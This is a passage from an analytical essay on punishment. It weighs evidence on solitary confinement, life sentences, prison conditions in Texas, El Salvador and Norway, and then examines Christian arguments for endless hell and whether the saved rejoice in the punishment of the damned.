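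This does not show that isolation made people seven times as likely to hurt themselves, because the jails used solitary to punish rule-breaking, and people who break rules may be more distressed to begin with. Self-harm also peaked shortly before people entered solitary. Many prisoners told clinicians that they hurt themselves to stay out of it, since jail staff might send them to a treatment unit instead. (The article is inconsistent about what happened afterwards, as its text gives a higher rate for days outside solitary and its table gives a higher rate for days inside.) The peak before entry weakens the case that isolation damages minds, but it is good evidence of how much people dread it.

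New York later banned solitary confinement for adolescents in its jails, in February 2015, which provided a rough experiment. *Assessing the Association of Solitary Confinement Ban With Adolescent Self-Harm* (Silverman, Solimo and colleagues, 2022) found self-harm in 4.2 percent of adolescents' stays before the ban and 3.4 percent after it. Other things may have changed in the jails at the same time, but this modest fall is closer to what one would expect if solitary caused some of the self-harm and rule-breakers' existing troubles caused much of the rest.

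*Association of Restrictive Housing During Incarceration With Mortality After Release* (Brinkley-Rubinstein, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2019) followed 229,274 people who left North Carolina's prisons between 2000 and 2015. Those who had spent any time in solitary confinement were 24 percent more likely to die in their first year out, 78 percent more likely to die by suicide in that year, and 127 percent more likely to die of an opioid overdose in the first two weeks.

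Those percentages rely heavily on statistical adjustment. The raw death rates were about 7.2 per thousand person-years for people who had been in solitary and 6.6 for people who had not, a gap of 9 percent. The adjustment is reasonable, since the isolated prisoners were younger and would be expected to die less often, but the researchers had no record of why each person was isolated. A violent temper, for example, could lead to both solitary and an early death. Still, the risk rose with time in solitary, from 17 percent higher for stays of up to 14 days to 34 percent higher for longer ones, so harm seems to start before the Mandela limit and grow after it. More than two-thirds of the prison terms that included solitary went past 14 days.

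The psychologist Craig Haney told the US Senate that he had assessed about 1,000 isolated prisoners. In *The Psychological Effects of Solitary Confinement* (2018), he argues that studies since the early nineteenth century have consistently found serious distress in isolation units, and that two recent studies that found otherwise are so flawed that they should be disregarded.

The best-known contrary result comes from Colorado, where, between 2007 and 2010, researchers gave 270 male prisoners written psychological tests about every three months for a year. Some were in administrative segregation, alone in a cell for about 23 hours a day. Others were in ordinary prisons or in a prison for people with severe mental illness. The isolated men had many symptoms, but so did most of the comparison groups, and all the groups improved at first. Isolated men with mental illness did not get worse faster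 than those without it.

Critics objected that the men took their first test an average of 30 days after entering segregation, that some moved between the groups during the year, and that the results rested on prisoners' self-reports. In the National Institute of Justice's *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study* (2017), the lead researcher, Maureen O'Keefe, replied that interviews also rely on self-report and that the prisoners had been willing to admit to many symptoms. She conceded that the ratings by guards and clinicians contributed little. Jamie Fellner of Human Rights Watch, a long-standing critic of such prisons who sat on the study's advisory board, called it ["a serious piece of research"](Solitary Watch's *Controversial Colorado Study Shows Prisoners “Improve” in Solitary Confinement*).

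The two sides partly measure different things. Colorado's segregated men could earn televisions and extra family visits, and O'Keefe herself warned against applying her results to harsher systems. A test that starts after a month would also miss any damage done in the first weeks. A man whose depression score stays level for a year may still be miserable every day. There is strong evidence that isolation makes people suffer, but more mixed evidence that it commonly leaves lasting mental illness.

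### Is isolation for security?

Solitary confinement costs more than ordinary custody, so saving money can't be the reason for it. Older federal figures in The Journalist's Resource put the daily cost of a high-security prisoner at about $69 in ordinary custody and $93 in segregation. Prison staff mostly defend segregation as a way to protect people from violent prisoners, and some prisoners do attack others. But O'Keefe notes that critics have pointed to a lack of evidence that it reduces prison violence, and Colorado kept people in it for two years on average, sometimes for a series of lesser violations. By the test of excess, that looks like more than safety needs.

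Officials have also given up isolation when they found alternatives, which suggests they wanted order more than suffering. New York's jails stopped isolating people with serious mental illness, and North Carolina set up a diversion unit for them. Human Rights Watch (2011) wrote of how easily the pursuit of security "can slide into cruelty", which seems a fair description of most of this treatment. Punishing self-harm is harder to excuse. According to *Public Health and Prisons*, some American states treat it as a crime or a breach of prison rules.

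### Life sentences and the prospect of release

*A Matter of Life* (Nellis and Barry, 2025), a census for The Sentencing Project, which campaigns against long sentences, reports that 194,803 people were serving life in American prisons in 2024, or one prisoner in six. Of these, 97,160 could be considered for parole and 56,245 could not. The other 41,398 were serving "virtual life", or terms of 50 years or more. The number serving life without parole has risen 68 percent since 2003 and is the highest ever, although the total prison population fell 13 percent after 2020. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and an estimated 83 percent of the world's prisoners serving life without parole.

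Prosecutors sometimes seek life without parole instead of the death penalty. The Marshall Project (2025) describes the case of Jose Ibarra, who murdered the student Laken Riley in Georgia. Politicians had made the killing a national issue, but the prosecutor asked for life without parole.

Prevention explains these sentences less well as prisoners age. Nearly two-fifths of those serving life are 55 or older, and Nellis and Barry cite studies in which released lifers reoffended far less than other prisoners. A legislature that cared only about safety would want someone to check, after 25 years, whether a prisoner was still dangerous. Life without parole rules out that check, except through clemency. Legislators might still have a preventive reason to rule it out if they expect parole boards to make mistakes, since a prisoner released by mistake could kill someone.

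In *Vinter and Others v United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of three murderers serving whole-life orders in England. One of them, Douglas Vinter, had killed his wife after his release from a sentence for an earlier murder. The Home Secretary could free such prisoners on compassionate grounds, but the published policy covered only those who were dying or badly incapacitated. The court found, by 16 votes to 1, a violation of the ban on inhuman or degrading punishment.

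The court reasoned that a state may detain someone only while a legitimate purpose justifies it, such as punishment, deterrence, public protection or rehabilitation. The balance between these purposes can change over decades, and only a review can show whether it has. A prisoner who can never be released also can't atone, whatever he does, and his punishment grows heavier the longer he lives. The judges therefore required a real possibility of review, and noted that international practice favoured one within 25 years. They did not say that anyone must be released, so a prisoner who stays dangerous may still die in prison.

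A strict retributivist could answer that a murder doesn't become less serious with time. The court accepted retribution as a proper purpose but assumed that a prisoner could eventually have been punished enough, which Kant would have denied. But a retributivist could also object that a whole-life sentence takes perhaps forty more years from a man of twenty than from a man of sixty for the same crime, which fits badly with proportionality. In 2017 the court accepted the English system after judges there had read the Home Secretary's power more broadly, though critics thought little had changed for the prisoners.

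### Heat, crowding and money

Most Texas prisons lack full air conditioning, and summer temperatures in the cells can pass 100°F (38°C), though no court imposes heat as part of a sentence. The epidemiologist Julie Skarha and her colleagues estimated in 2022 that heat may have caused 271 deaths in the uncooled prisons between 2001 and 2019, about 13 percent of all deaths there in the warm months. In March 2025 the federal judge Robert Pitman called the treatment of these prisoners "plainly unconstitutional" but declined to order temporary cooling immediately, partly because it might delay a permanent solution.

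Texas has estimated that cooling all its prisons would cost more than a billion dollars. Cost is a real obstacle, but probably not the only one. The state already requires county jails to keep cells between 65 and 85°F, at the counties' expense. John Whitmire, who long chaired the state senate's criminal justice committee, objected to buying air conditioning for prisoners when law-abiding Texans went without it. Someone who holds this view need not want prisoners to suffer, but gives their suffering low priority in public spending.

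Rich countries with milder reputations also let prisons deteriorate. *Association of Overcrowding and Turnover with Self-Harm in a Swiss Pre-Trial Prison* reports that Geneva's pre-trial prison ran at an average of 177 percent of its capacity between 2011 and 2017, and that self-harm rose with the crowding. Most of the people held there had not been convicted, so their suffering cannot be justified as deserved punishment.

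### El Salvador's open harshness

El Salvador's government advertises how bad its prisons are. Since March 2022 it has arrested tens of thousands of people under emergency powers aimed at gangs. In 2023 it opened the Terrorism Confinement Center (CECOT), which it says can hold 40,000. Men there sleep on bare metal bunks in crowded cells under lights that never go off, and they get no family visits. The justice minister, Gustavo Villatoro, has said the prisoners will never return to their communities.

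Much of this is a warning. In April 2022 President Nayib Bukele threatened to stop feeding jailed gang members if the gangs outside took revenge, which made the prisoners hostages, like a traitor's family. In March 2025, after the United States had sent more than 200 Venezuelans to CECOT, Kristi Noem, then the US homeland security secretary, filmed a message in front of a packed cell there, telling migrants that they could end up in it too. Voters re-elected Bukele in 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote, but murders had fallen steeply and many people could walk through their own neighbourhoods again, so the result doesn't show that voters wanted prisoners to suffer.

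Human Rights Watch and the Salvadoran group Cristosal interviewed 40 of the Venezuelans after their release and reported in November 2025 that guards had beaten them repeatedly. Former detainees recalled an official greeting them with the words "You have arrived in hell". Deterrence explains these unfilmed beatings less well, because they could frighten other prisoners but not migrants who never heard of them.

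### Norway's alternative

Norwegian prisons try to limit punishment to the loss of liberty. Under what officials call the principle of normality, prisoners keep their other rights, and life inside should resemble life outside as far as security allows. The maximum sentence for most crimes is 21 years, although courts can extend the detention of dangerous people by up to five years at a time. Norway still holds that punishment should hurt, but only through the loss of liberty. The jurist Johannes Andenæs defined punishment as an evil that the state intends the offender to feel as an evil.

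Comparisons of reoffending overstate Norway's advantage over the United States because Norway's usual figure of 20 percent counts new convictions within two years, while the American figure of 66 percent counts arrests within three. In 2020, Manudeep Bhuller and three other economists found better evidence by comparing similar Norwegian defendants who happened to come before stricter or more lenient judges. Prison reduced the chance of reoffending within five years by more than 25 percentage points, mostly among people who had been out of work and who got training in prison. A government that cared only about reducing crime would have good reason to copy this approach.

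Norway still isolates some prisoners. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in 2011, has several rooms and a games console but has spent more than a decade almost entirely apart from other prisoners. An Oslo court rejected his complaint about this isolation in February 2024. His case is extreme, and the authorities cite security, but in 2019 the parliamentary ombudsman reported that about a quarter of all prisoners were locked in their cells for at least 16 hours a day, often because the prisons had too few staff or unsuitable buildings.

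## How did Christian thinkers defend endless torment, and does the argument work?

The European judges who ruled on whole-life sentences assumed that even a murderer might one day have been punished enough. Under the doctrine of eternal conscious torment, the damned suffer consciously forever, so neither murderers nor ordinary sinners ever reach that point. Christian thinkers based the doctrine on a few passages in the Bible. Critics objected that nobody does enough wrong in one lifetime to deserve endless pain. The best-known reply, the infinite-offence argument, is that a sin against an infinite God is infinitely grave and so deserves infinite punishment. This argument probably fails, and the main alternative defence gives up part of the doctrine.

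### The biblical texts

In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus describes a last judgment where people who neglected the hungry, the sick and prisoners "go away into eternal punishment" while the righteous enter eternal life (25:46). In Mark 9 he calls hell a place where "their worm never dies, and the fire is never quenched". Revelation is more explicit about pain. In chapter 14 an angel warns that people who worship a monster called the beast will have no rest day or night and the smoke of their torment will rise for ever. In chapter 20 God's enemies are thrown into a lake of fire.

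These passages are open to dispute. Mark's worm and fire come from the end of Isaiah, where they consume dead bodies, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hell* notes that this image suggests unconsciousness or even non-existence. In Revelation 20, the torment "day and night" is that of the devil, the beast and a false prophet. Human beings enter the same lake a few verses later, but the author calls their fate the "second death".

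Scholars have argued most about *aiōnios*, the Greek word in Matthew that most English Bibles translate as "eternal". It comes from *aiōn*, an age, and some scholars think it means "belonging to the age to come" and does not indicate duration. The Letter of Jude uses the same word for the fire that destroyed Sodom, and that fire stopped burning long ago.

Augustine, in *City of God* (finished in 426), answered Christians who thought that "eternal punishment" only meant a long one. He replied that Christ used the same word for the punishment of the damned and the life of the saints in a single sentence, Matthew 25:46, so if the punishment ends, the life must end too. This is a strong argument against the view that the damned will eventually be freed, but a much weaker one against the view that they die for good, because a death that is never reversed is also permanent. The verse therefore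 supports a permanent punishment better than a painful one, and the case for endless pain depends heavily on Revelation, a book of visions.

### Augustine on short crimes and long punishments

Augustine thought that the fire was material and that God would miraculously keep the bodies of the damned from burning up. Some critics found it unjust to punish anyone for ever for brief sins. In the same book, which Standard Ebooks publishes in translation, Augustine answered that no law has ever matched the length of a penalty to the length of the crime. He went through the eight kinds of penalty that Cicero had listed, including prison, exile and slavery, and found that only retaliation in kind could be as quick as the offence. A man might be whipped for hours, he noted, for kissing someone else's wife. Even in an execution, he thought, the real penalty was permanent exile from the society of the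 living, much as damnation is exile from the city of God.

Augustine was right that a punishment can reasonably last longer than the crime, as when a court gives thirty years for a murder that took a minute. But a court can also give too many years, so critics have a better objection, that the total suffering is too great for the wrong. Cicero's penalties all end at death, and Augustine admitted that the only reason they were not eternal was that life is not. Even execution, which is permanent, ends the person's suffering.

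Augustine defended endless torment by arguing that human beings cannot see how terrible the first sin was. Adam had enjoyed God's company, and the more he enjoyed it, the more wicked he was to abandon it. Augustine held that all humanity inherited Adam's guilt and was condemned with him. God then rescued some people to display mercy and left many more under punishment to display justice.

The last point is a reason why God might punish some people, but it assumes that they deserve it. The point about Adam is more interesting, because Augustine measured Adam's guilt by the advantages he had enjoyed. By that standard, someone who has never known God should be much less guilty than Adam.

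### Anselm, Aquinas and Edwards

Anselm (1033–1109), archbishop of Canterbury, illustrated the infinite-offence argument in *Cur Deus Homo* ("Why God Became Man"), a dialogue with a monk named Boso. He defined sin as failing to give God his due, which is obedience in every wish, and held that a sinner must make a payment in proportion to his guilt. He asked Boso to imagine that God forbade him to look in a certain direction. Boso agreed that he should not look even if the whole universe, or infinitely many universes, would otherwise perish. Anselm concluded that a single forbidden look creates a debt greater than all creation, which no human being could pay.

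Anselm's main purpose was to explain why only a God who became man could pay the debt. The same reasoning seemed to justify endless punishment, since no finite amount of suffering could pay it either. But even if Boso is right about the look, this shows only that no benefit can justify disobeying God. Many people think it would be wrong to torture an innocent child however many lives it saved, but they do not conclude that the torturer deserves infinite punishment.

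Thomas Aquinas accepted only half of the infinite-offence argument. In *The Summa Theologica* (1947 translation), he gives it to an imaginary objector, who says that striking a king is worse than striking a private person and that God is infinitely greater than a king. In his view, a sinner turns away from God, who is an infinite good, and towards a finite good such as money. For turning away, the sinner suffers the "pain of loss", which is infinite because he has lost God. For turning towards the money, he suffers the "pain of sense", such as burning, which is finite.

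Aquinas thought that hell lasts for ever because of the damage a mortal sin does, not because the sin is so grave. He held that a mortal sin destroys charity, the love that binds a person's will to God, much as an injury can destroy sight. Only God can restore charity, and until he does, the sinner's will stays disordered and the debt of punishment remains. Lesser sins leave charity intact, so they deserve only temporary punishment.

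This explains why the damned might stay guilty, but it makes the length of their punishment depend on God, who could repair the damage and does not. Aquinas also wrote that eternal punishment benefits people who avoid sin because they fear it. That gives God a reason to threaten hell while living people can still be deterred, but no reason to continue it after the last judgment, when everyone's fate is settled. Only desert could justify punishment after that point. Aquinas denied that God delights in punishments for their own sake, and said that God delights in the order of justice, which requires them.

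The New England preacher Jonathan Edwards (1703–1758) had fewer reservations. In *The Justice of God in the Damnation of Sinners*, he argued that a crime is worse the stronger our obligation not to commit it. Our obligation to love, honour and obey someone depends on how lovely, honourable and authoritative they are. God has all three qualities to an infinite degree, so any sin against him breaks an infinite obligation.

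Edwards also argued that a single sinful thought would be enough to deserve hell. He compared sin to a line of infinite length, which has no volume if it has no breadth or thickness, but infinite volume if it has any breadth and thickness, however little. In the same way, he thought, a sin that is tiny in every other respect is infinitely evil because it offends an infinite being.

### The argument in steps

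The argument can be written as follows:

1. The more serious a wrong is, the more punishment the wrongdoer deserves.
2. Other things being equal, a wrong is more serious the higher the status of its victim.
3. There is no limit to how much more serious a higher status can make it.
4. God's status is infinite.
5. Every sin wrongs God.
6. Therefore every sin is infinitely serious, and every sinner deserves infinite punishment.
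7. A human being can suffer only a finite amount in a finite time.
8. Therefore only endless punishment can give sinners what they deserve.

Philosophers often leave out step 3, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy does in its version. Leaving it out hides the argument's weakest point, because someone can agree that status matters and still deny that it matters without limit.

### Why a milder hell is still disproportionate

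Endless pain at any constant level above zero eventually adds up to more than any finite amount. This is true even of the gentler hell that many believers imagine when they find the infinite-offence argument hard to accept. Pain of intensity *e* adds up to *e* × *T* after *T* years, so if the worst tyrant in history deserves a total of *M*, the punishment exceeds that total once *T* is greater than *M* ÷ *e*.

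Suppose the tyrant deserves a million years of burning, and hell is only an ache one millionth as bad. After a trillion years he will have suffered all he deserves, and the ache will still go on forever. The American actor Kirk Cameron made much the same point when he said that after a billion years the damned are not one second closer to the end. Christ Over All's *Hell and the Character of God*, which defends endless torment, attributes his doubts to "emotional incredulity", but he is right that the time remaining never gets shorter.

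An eternity in hell would not add up to infinite pain if the pain faded fast enough or if hell did not hurt. If each year hurt half as much as the one before, the total would be only twice the pain of the first year. But if the second year hurt half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the total would still have no limit. According to Lembke's *Even more happiness in hell* (2024), the biologist St George Mivart argued in 1892 that hell is horrible only compared with heaven and is a very happy place by earthly standards. The Catholic Church put his article on its list of forbidden books almost immediately.

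Some people doubt that small pains add up like this, and think no number of years with a mild ache could be as bad as one year of burning. They could consistently accept an endless mild hell as a punishment for terrible crimes. But their doubt doesn't help Augustine or Edwards, because burning for ever is plainly worse than burning for a thousand years. Saying that desert concerns only how much a punishment hurts at each moment doesn't help either, since a life sentence would then be no harsher than one night in the same cell.

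### Does the victim's status make a wrong worse?

The best support for step 2 comes from comparing victims. Killing a person seems worse than killing a dog, and a defender can say that God is far above humans, as humans are above dogs.

Comparisons between human beings are less helpful. Modern courts punish an attack on a president more severely than an attack on a neighbour, but Effingham (2024), in *Would God Really Send Me to Hell for Stealing a Wispa Bar?*, attributes this to deterrence, because attacks on politicians threaten democracy. Nobody can threaten God in that way. Effingham suggests that the victim's goodness matters instead. He thinks it is worse to steal £100,000 from a hard-working doctor who volunteers at weekends than from a dishonest politician who wastes his money.

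A simpler explanation of Effingham's example is that the doctor would have done more good with the money. But stealing from God deprives nobody of anything, and Anselm himself insisted that God lacks nothing and could replace the universe as easily as he made it.

In *Hell and the God of Justice* (1975), Marilyn McCord Adams argued that we judge guilt more by the offender than by the victim. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Face Value* (2022), she compared a case in which the missionary doctor Albert Schweitzer slaps a man called White with one in which a man called Green slaps Schweitzer. If guilt depended on the victim's goodness, Green's slap would be worse. Adams thought Schweitzer's was, if anything, more culpable, because he had spent years learning self-control and we expect more of him. On her view, human beings who sin against God are in Green's position.

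One can accept both ideas and hold that guilt depends partly on the victim and partly on the offender. The argument then fails, because the victim's infinite goodness alone does not determine how guilty the offender is.

### Can seriousness grow without limit?

Suppose stealing from a saint is 1.5 times as bad as stealing from a crook, and stealing from an angel is 1.9 times as bad. Stealing from God could then be exactly twice as bad, and seriousness would always increase with the victim's goodness without ever becoming infinite. Defenders therefore need a reason to think that it increases without limit, and examples about doctors and politicians cannot provide one.

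The step from "perfect" to "infinite" also needs an argument. The Catholic apologist Ethan Muse argued on a podcast that the wrongness of an offence scales with the dignity of its victim. *Do We Deserve Infinite Suffering?*, a blog post answering him, asks why a being who always acts rightly should have infinite dignity rather than twice the dignity of someone who acts rightly half the time. Theologians who call God infinite have often meant that his power and knowledge have no limits, which is different from giving him infinite dignity on a scale that also measures humans and animals.

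Effingham thinks the argument is better than it first appears, but concludes that it solves only what he calls the logical problem of hell. It may show that an eternal hell is compatible with a just God, but hell would still be evidence against such a God. This conclusion is much weaker than that of Edwards, who thought that nothing was "more agreeable to the common sense of mankind" than measuring sins by the dignity of the person offended.

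### Does every sin wrong God, and can a person be infinitely guilty?

Step 5 is easy to accept if sin is disobedience, as Anselm held, but then it covers only people who know about God's commands. Effingham rejects this defence because it would be unreasonable to punish isolated tribespeople for breaking a rule they had never heard of, or atheists for breaking one they had good reason to think was fictional.

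Effingham offers two other defences. One is that God sees every wrong and feels outrage. Effingham imagines urinating against a church wall, thinking nobody is there, while a bus full of nuns looks on in horror. He is still to blame for upsetting them. The other defence is that God loves everyone and is saddened when anyone is harmed, like the relatives who make statements to a court after a murder.

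Both defences assume that God can suffer, which the classical tradition denied. Effingham says most Christian theologians and philosophers now reject that tradition, so this may not trouble a modern believer. But he also remarks that a perfect being would feel only a "whit of outrage" about a stolen chocolate bar, which should trouble them more. The harm to God would then be tiny, so the infinity would have to come entirely from God's status, through step 3.

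Even if a wrong against God were infinitely serious, the person who committed it might not be infinitely guilty. Adams asked in 1993 how a finite being acting in "ambiguity, ignorance, and illusion" could deserve an infinite penalty. In *The Problem of Hell*, published the same year, the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig pointed out that intentions affect how much punishment someone deserves, which is why premeditated murder is worse than killing in a rage. Someone who steals a chocolate bar rarely intends to defy an infinite being, so the theft may not deserve infinite punishment.

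A defender could reply that people are often responsible for more than they foresaw. English criminal law requires an attacker to "take his victim as he finds him", so someone who wounds a person with an unusually weak heart can be guilty of killing them. This is the defender's best parallel, but the rule assigns responsibility for damage, and Anselm's God suffers none. Courts also consider what the attacker intended when sentencing.

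Muse also argues that critics should distrust their moral intuitions, because saints such as Padre Pio and Alphonsus Liguori thought they deserved hell. This is weak evidence, since both men already accepted the doctrine. According to the blog post, almost nobody outside a religion has ever thought that people deserve endless suffering.

### If every sin is infinite, are they all equal?

Aquinas noticed that a penalty infinite in every respect would make the punishments of all mortal sins equal, because one infinite is not greater than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heaven and Hell in Christian Thought* compares God on this view to a king who executes jaywalkers as well as murderers. Effingham sees one advantage in treating every sin alike, because if some number of sins deserved hell and one fewer did not, the dividing line would be arbitrary.

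Augustine replied that the damned suffer for equally long but with different intensity, either because the fire is hotter for some or because they feel it differently. If a murderer suffers ten units a year and a thief one, then on any given date the murderer has suffered ten times as much. But the thief will eventually reach any total the murderer has reached, after ten times as long, and then suffer more.

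Varying the intensity of endless torment to restore proportion raises a deeper problem. If a thief and a murderer both deserve infinite punishment, that cannot explain why the thief's fire should be cooler. To set the temperatures, God would need a finite measure of how bad theft and murder are, but he could use the same measure to set a finite total punishment.

If sinners deserve infinite punishment, proportionality also stops limiting how much they may be made to suffer. The blog post argues that God could double a sinner's pain every millisecond and still be lenient, since no finite amount would be a measurable part of what the sinner deserved. If deserved suffering is good, as positive retributivists believe, and everyone deserves an infinite amount, it is also hard to see why anaesthetics are good. Muse could answer that only God has the right to deliver this punishment, much as nobody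 may redistribute an unfair inheritance. That might forbid people to torture each other, but it would not make their suffering bad.

### Do the damned keep sinning?

Many recent defenders of hell rely on the choices of the damned rather than the size of the offence. Rooney (2024), in *‘Hell? Yes!’*, argues against objections that damnation could never be a person's own fault, and Sijuwade (2025), in *The Problem of Hell*, worries that saving everyone, as Adams proposed, would threaten human freedom. Some theologians criticise the infinite-offence argument itself. Brennan (2025), in *The Problem of Infinite Majesty and Infinite Punishment*, says the argument damages the divine attributes it is supposed to protect.

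The fallback closest to retribution is that the damned keep sinning in hell and so keep earning punishment. Charles Seymour defended a version of this in 1998 and in a 2000 book, and Kenneth Himma examined it in *Eternally Incorrigible* (2003). Aquinas quoted an older, related argument from Pope Gregory the Great, who said that the wicked would have liked to live for ever so that they could go on sinning for ever. In Gregory's argument, God punishes people for sins they would have committed, whereas in the modern version they actually commit them.

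The modern reply solves the arithmetic without any infinite sin. Suppose someone enters hell deserving 1,000 years, and each year there they commit new sins that deserve another six months. They will have served everything they owe after 2,000 years:

1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2,000

If someone who deserves 1,000 years in hell keeps sinning there, and each year's sins deserve another nine-tenths of a year, the punishment lasts 10,000 years. If each year's sins deserve a year or more, the punishment never ends, even though no single sin deserves more than a finite penalty and nobody ever suffers more than they have earned.

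The defense that the damned go on sinning in hell concedes that nothing anyone does on earth deserves endless torment. It makes the argument of Anselm and Edwards unnecessary, but hell is then endless only if the damned sin fast enough to keep adding to their punishment, and it is far from obvious that they would. Someone might curse God while burning, but a court would hardly add a year to a prisoner's sentence because he swore at the guards who were beating him.

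The reply also depends on whether the damned can stop sinning. If they can, some of them might repent, and hell may not be endless for anyone. Seymour accepts that they remain free, so he can say that they never leave hell, but not that they never could. If they cannot stop, it is doubtful that they deserve more punishment for continuing to sin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that God might take away their ability to repent as a punishment, but then he would be creating the conditions for the sins he punishes.

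Defenders usually answer that people can be responsible for acts they can no longer avoid if they brought this on themselves, like a driver too drunk to steer. But courts blame such drivers for choosing to drink and drive, which was a finite choice with finite guilt. If all the sins in hell trace back to choices made in one lifetime, their guilt is finite too, and the original objection still applies.

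The reply also fits the main proof-text badly. In Matthew 25 the king condemns people for failing to help the hungry and the sick, and he gives the whole sentence before any of them enters the fire.

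## Did believers expect the saved to enjoy the punishment of the damned?

Some of the most influential Christian theologians taught that the saved would watch God punish the damned and would be happier for it. Most of them denied that the saved would enjoy the pain itself, saying instead that they would rejoice in God's justice and in their own escape. On this view the saved would not be sadists, but they could still care whether the damned suffered.

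### Tertullian and Gregory

Tertullian, a Christian writer in Roman Carthage, wrote *The Shows* to persuade Christians to stay away from chariot races, plays and arena fights. The notes in C. Dodgson's 1842 translation, *Of Public Shows*, date the work to 201 at the latest. Roman governors sometimes put Christians to death in this period. Tertullian ended by promising his readers a better spectacle at the last judgment. He expected to see persecuting governors in fiercer fires than they had lit for Christians, philosophers burning beside the pupils they had misled, and a charioteer glowing in a chariot of flame. "Which sight gives me joy?" he asked. He thought he might ignore the entertainers, because he would rather stare at the people who had attacked Christ.

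Tertullian's passage is partly a joke, since the punishments are puns on the victims' jobs. Mattei (2013), in *Spectacles des derniers temps*, reads it as the brilliant end to a speech about the true shows for Christians. Edward Gibbon condemned it, while the church historian August Neander admired its "lively faith". But people joke about things they want, and Tertullian evidently thought readers who loved the games would find the spectacle he offered attractive.

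Pope Gregory the Great was more cautious. In his *Dialogues*, written in 593 or 594, a deacon called Peter points out that a just master punishes a servant to reform him, and asks why God should burn people who can never reform. Gregory replies that God "taketh no pleasure in the torments of wretched men" but punishes them because he is just. The only benefit he describes is to the just, who can see the torments they have escaped and so remain grateful to God for ever.

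### Laughter in the Quran

The 83rd chapter of the Quran has a similar scene. Wicked people on earth laugh at believers and wink at one another as they pass. On the day of judgment, the believers laugh at the disbelievers (83:34) while watching from couches. The chapter ends with the question of whether the disbelievers have been repaid for what they did.

Classical commentators mostly read the laughter as repayment in kind. In the fourteenth century, Ibn Kathir explained that the believers laugh because the disbelievers had laughed at them. Four centuries earlier, al-Tabari passed on a report that paradise has openings through which a believer can look down at someone who was his enemy on earth. Al-Qurtubi recorded a harsher story, in which the damned are told they may leave, but when they run to the gates, the gates close in their faces and the believers laugh.

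The laughter in these readings is closer to Tertullian's than to the gratitude Gregory described. But it is directed only at former mockers and enemies, whereas Christian theologians described the saints responding to the damned in general.

### Aquinas's distinction

Thomas Aquinas gave the most careful account of what the saints would feel in Question 94 of the Supplement to his *Summa Theologiae*, which New Advent publishes as *The relations of the saints towards the damned*. Aquinas died before he finished the *Summa*, and his associate Reginald compiled the Supplement by abridging a commentary Aquinas had written at the start of his career. Nobody knows whether Aquinas would have said the same later.

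The argument has three steps:

1. The saints see the punishment of the damned. People understand a thing better beside its opposite, so the sight makes the saints' happiness "more delightful" and their thanks to God greater.
2. They do not pity the damned. To pity someone, in the sense that involves reason, is to wish their misery away. The saints can wish this for living sinners, who may still repent, but after the judgment they would be wishing against God's justice.
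3. They rejoice in the punishment indirectly. To rejoice in another person's pain as such is hatred, which the saints do not feel. But someone can rejoice in a bad thing because of something connected with it, and here the connected things are divine justice and the saints' own deliverance.

Aquinas compared this with Christians who rejoice in their own troubles because enduring them helps to earn eternal life.

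*Seeing the Damned from Heaven* (2022), a blog post defending Aquinas, argues that people often quote the first step as if he had said that the saints delight in the suffering. It also disputes the usual English translation, since the Latin word *poena* normally means "punishment", not "suffering", and the word translated as "more delightful" can mean something closer to "more acceptable".

The first complaint is fair, because feeling more pleasure by contrast with pain is different from taking pleasure in the pain. The point about *poena* matters less, because Aquinas thought that the damned really do burn, so saints who see their punishment perfectly must also see their pain.

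### Does the distinction hold?

Aquinas's saints are pleased by two things, their own deliverance and the just punishment of wrongdoers. These would produce different reactions if the saints learned that God had secretly pardoned everyone at the last moment, and that the hell they had been watching was an illusion. A saint who rejoiced only in her own deliverance would have lost nothing, and if she was kind, she would be delighted. But a saint who rejoiced because wrongdoers were getting what they deserved would be disappointed.

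The comparison with earthly troubles therefore fails. A Christian who is glad of an illness because it earns him a reward would presumably take the reward without the illness if he could. On a retributive view, however, the punishment of the damned is what justice consists of, not a means to it, so anyone who is glad of the justice is glad that the punishment is happening.

Aquinas's defenders could answer that the saints love the right order of things, whatever form it takes, and would have been as happy with a general pardon. Aquinas did write elsewhere in the *Summa* that God could have forgiven sin without requiring any amends and would have wronged nobody. But in Question 94 he says that the saints cannot want the punishment to stop because that would be contrary to justice.

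Aquinas's distinction separates the saints from the people he called savage, who would enjoy the pain of the innocent as well as the guilty, but not from positive retributivists. He probably would not have minded, since he described God's attitude in the same way.

### Edwards's sermon

Edwards made the same distinction in *The End of the Wicked Contemplated by the Righteous*, a sermon published in 1773, fifteen years after his death. The saints, unlike the devil, do not delight in misery for its own sake. They rejoice, he said, because punishment shows God's justice, power and majesty, and because God shows his love for them by destroying their enemies. Seeing the flames and hearing the "dolorous shrieks and cries" will also make them feel their own happiness more strongly.

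Only the first of these reasons depends on what the damned deserve. God could display his power by burning innocent people, and the contrast with heaven would be just as sharp. Edwards would have rejected punishing the innocent, because he thought no punishment could glorify God unless it was just. But his saints still enjoy several benefits of the suffering besides seeing justice done.

Edwards's pupil Samuel Hopkins went further. He thought that if the fire of hell ever went out, the light of heaven would dim and much of the happiness of the blessed would end. Aquinas had said only that the sight of the punishment adds to their joy.

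### Could anyone be happy while someone they love is in hell?

The main objection to this view is that many of the saved would love some of the damned. A mother who loves her son cannot be perfectly happy while he suffers, because his misery is bad for her too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher argued in the nineteenth century that the misery of the damned would therefore ruin the happiness of heaven. Thomas Talbott and other recent philosophers have developed the argument to defend universalism, the doctrine that everyone is finally saved.

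The older reply was that the saints' sympathies will change. In *Catena Aurea*, a collection of earlier comments on the Gospels, Aquinas quotes Gregory as saying that the just are compassionate by nature, but that their union with God's righteousness stops them from pitying the damned. Edwards said that God hates the damned and that the saints will love only what God loves. In his view, people must love everyone now because they cannot tell whom God has chosen, but in heaven they will know. He accepted that a lack of family feeling is a vice on earth, but held that "natural affection is no virtue in the saints in glory".

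This reply keeps the saints happy by removing their love for the damned, which most people see as part of the saints' goodness. Edwards could say that heaven corrects a mistake about who deserves love. But a mother doesn't usually love her son because she thinks God may have chosen him, so learning that God has not would give her no reason to stop loving him.

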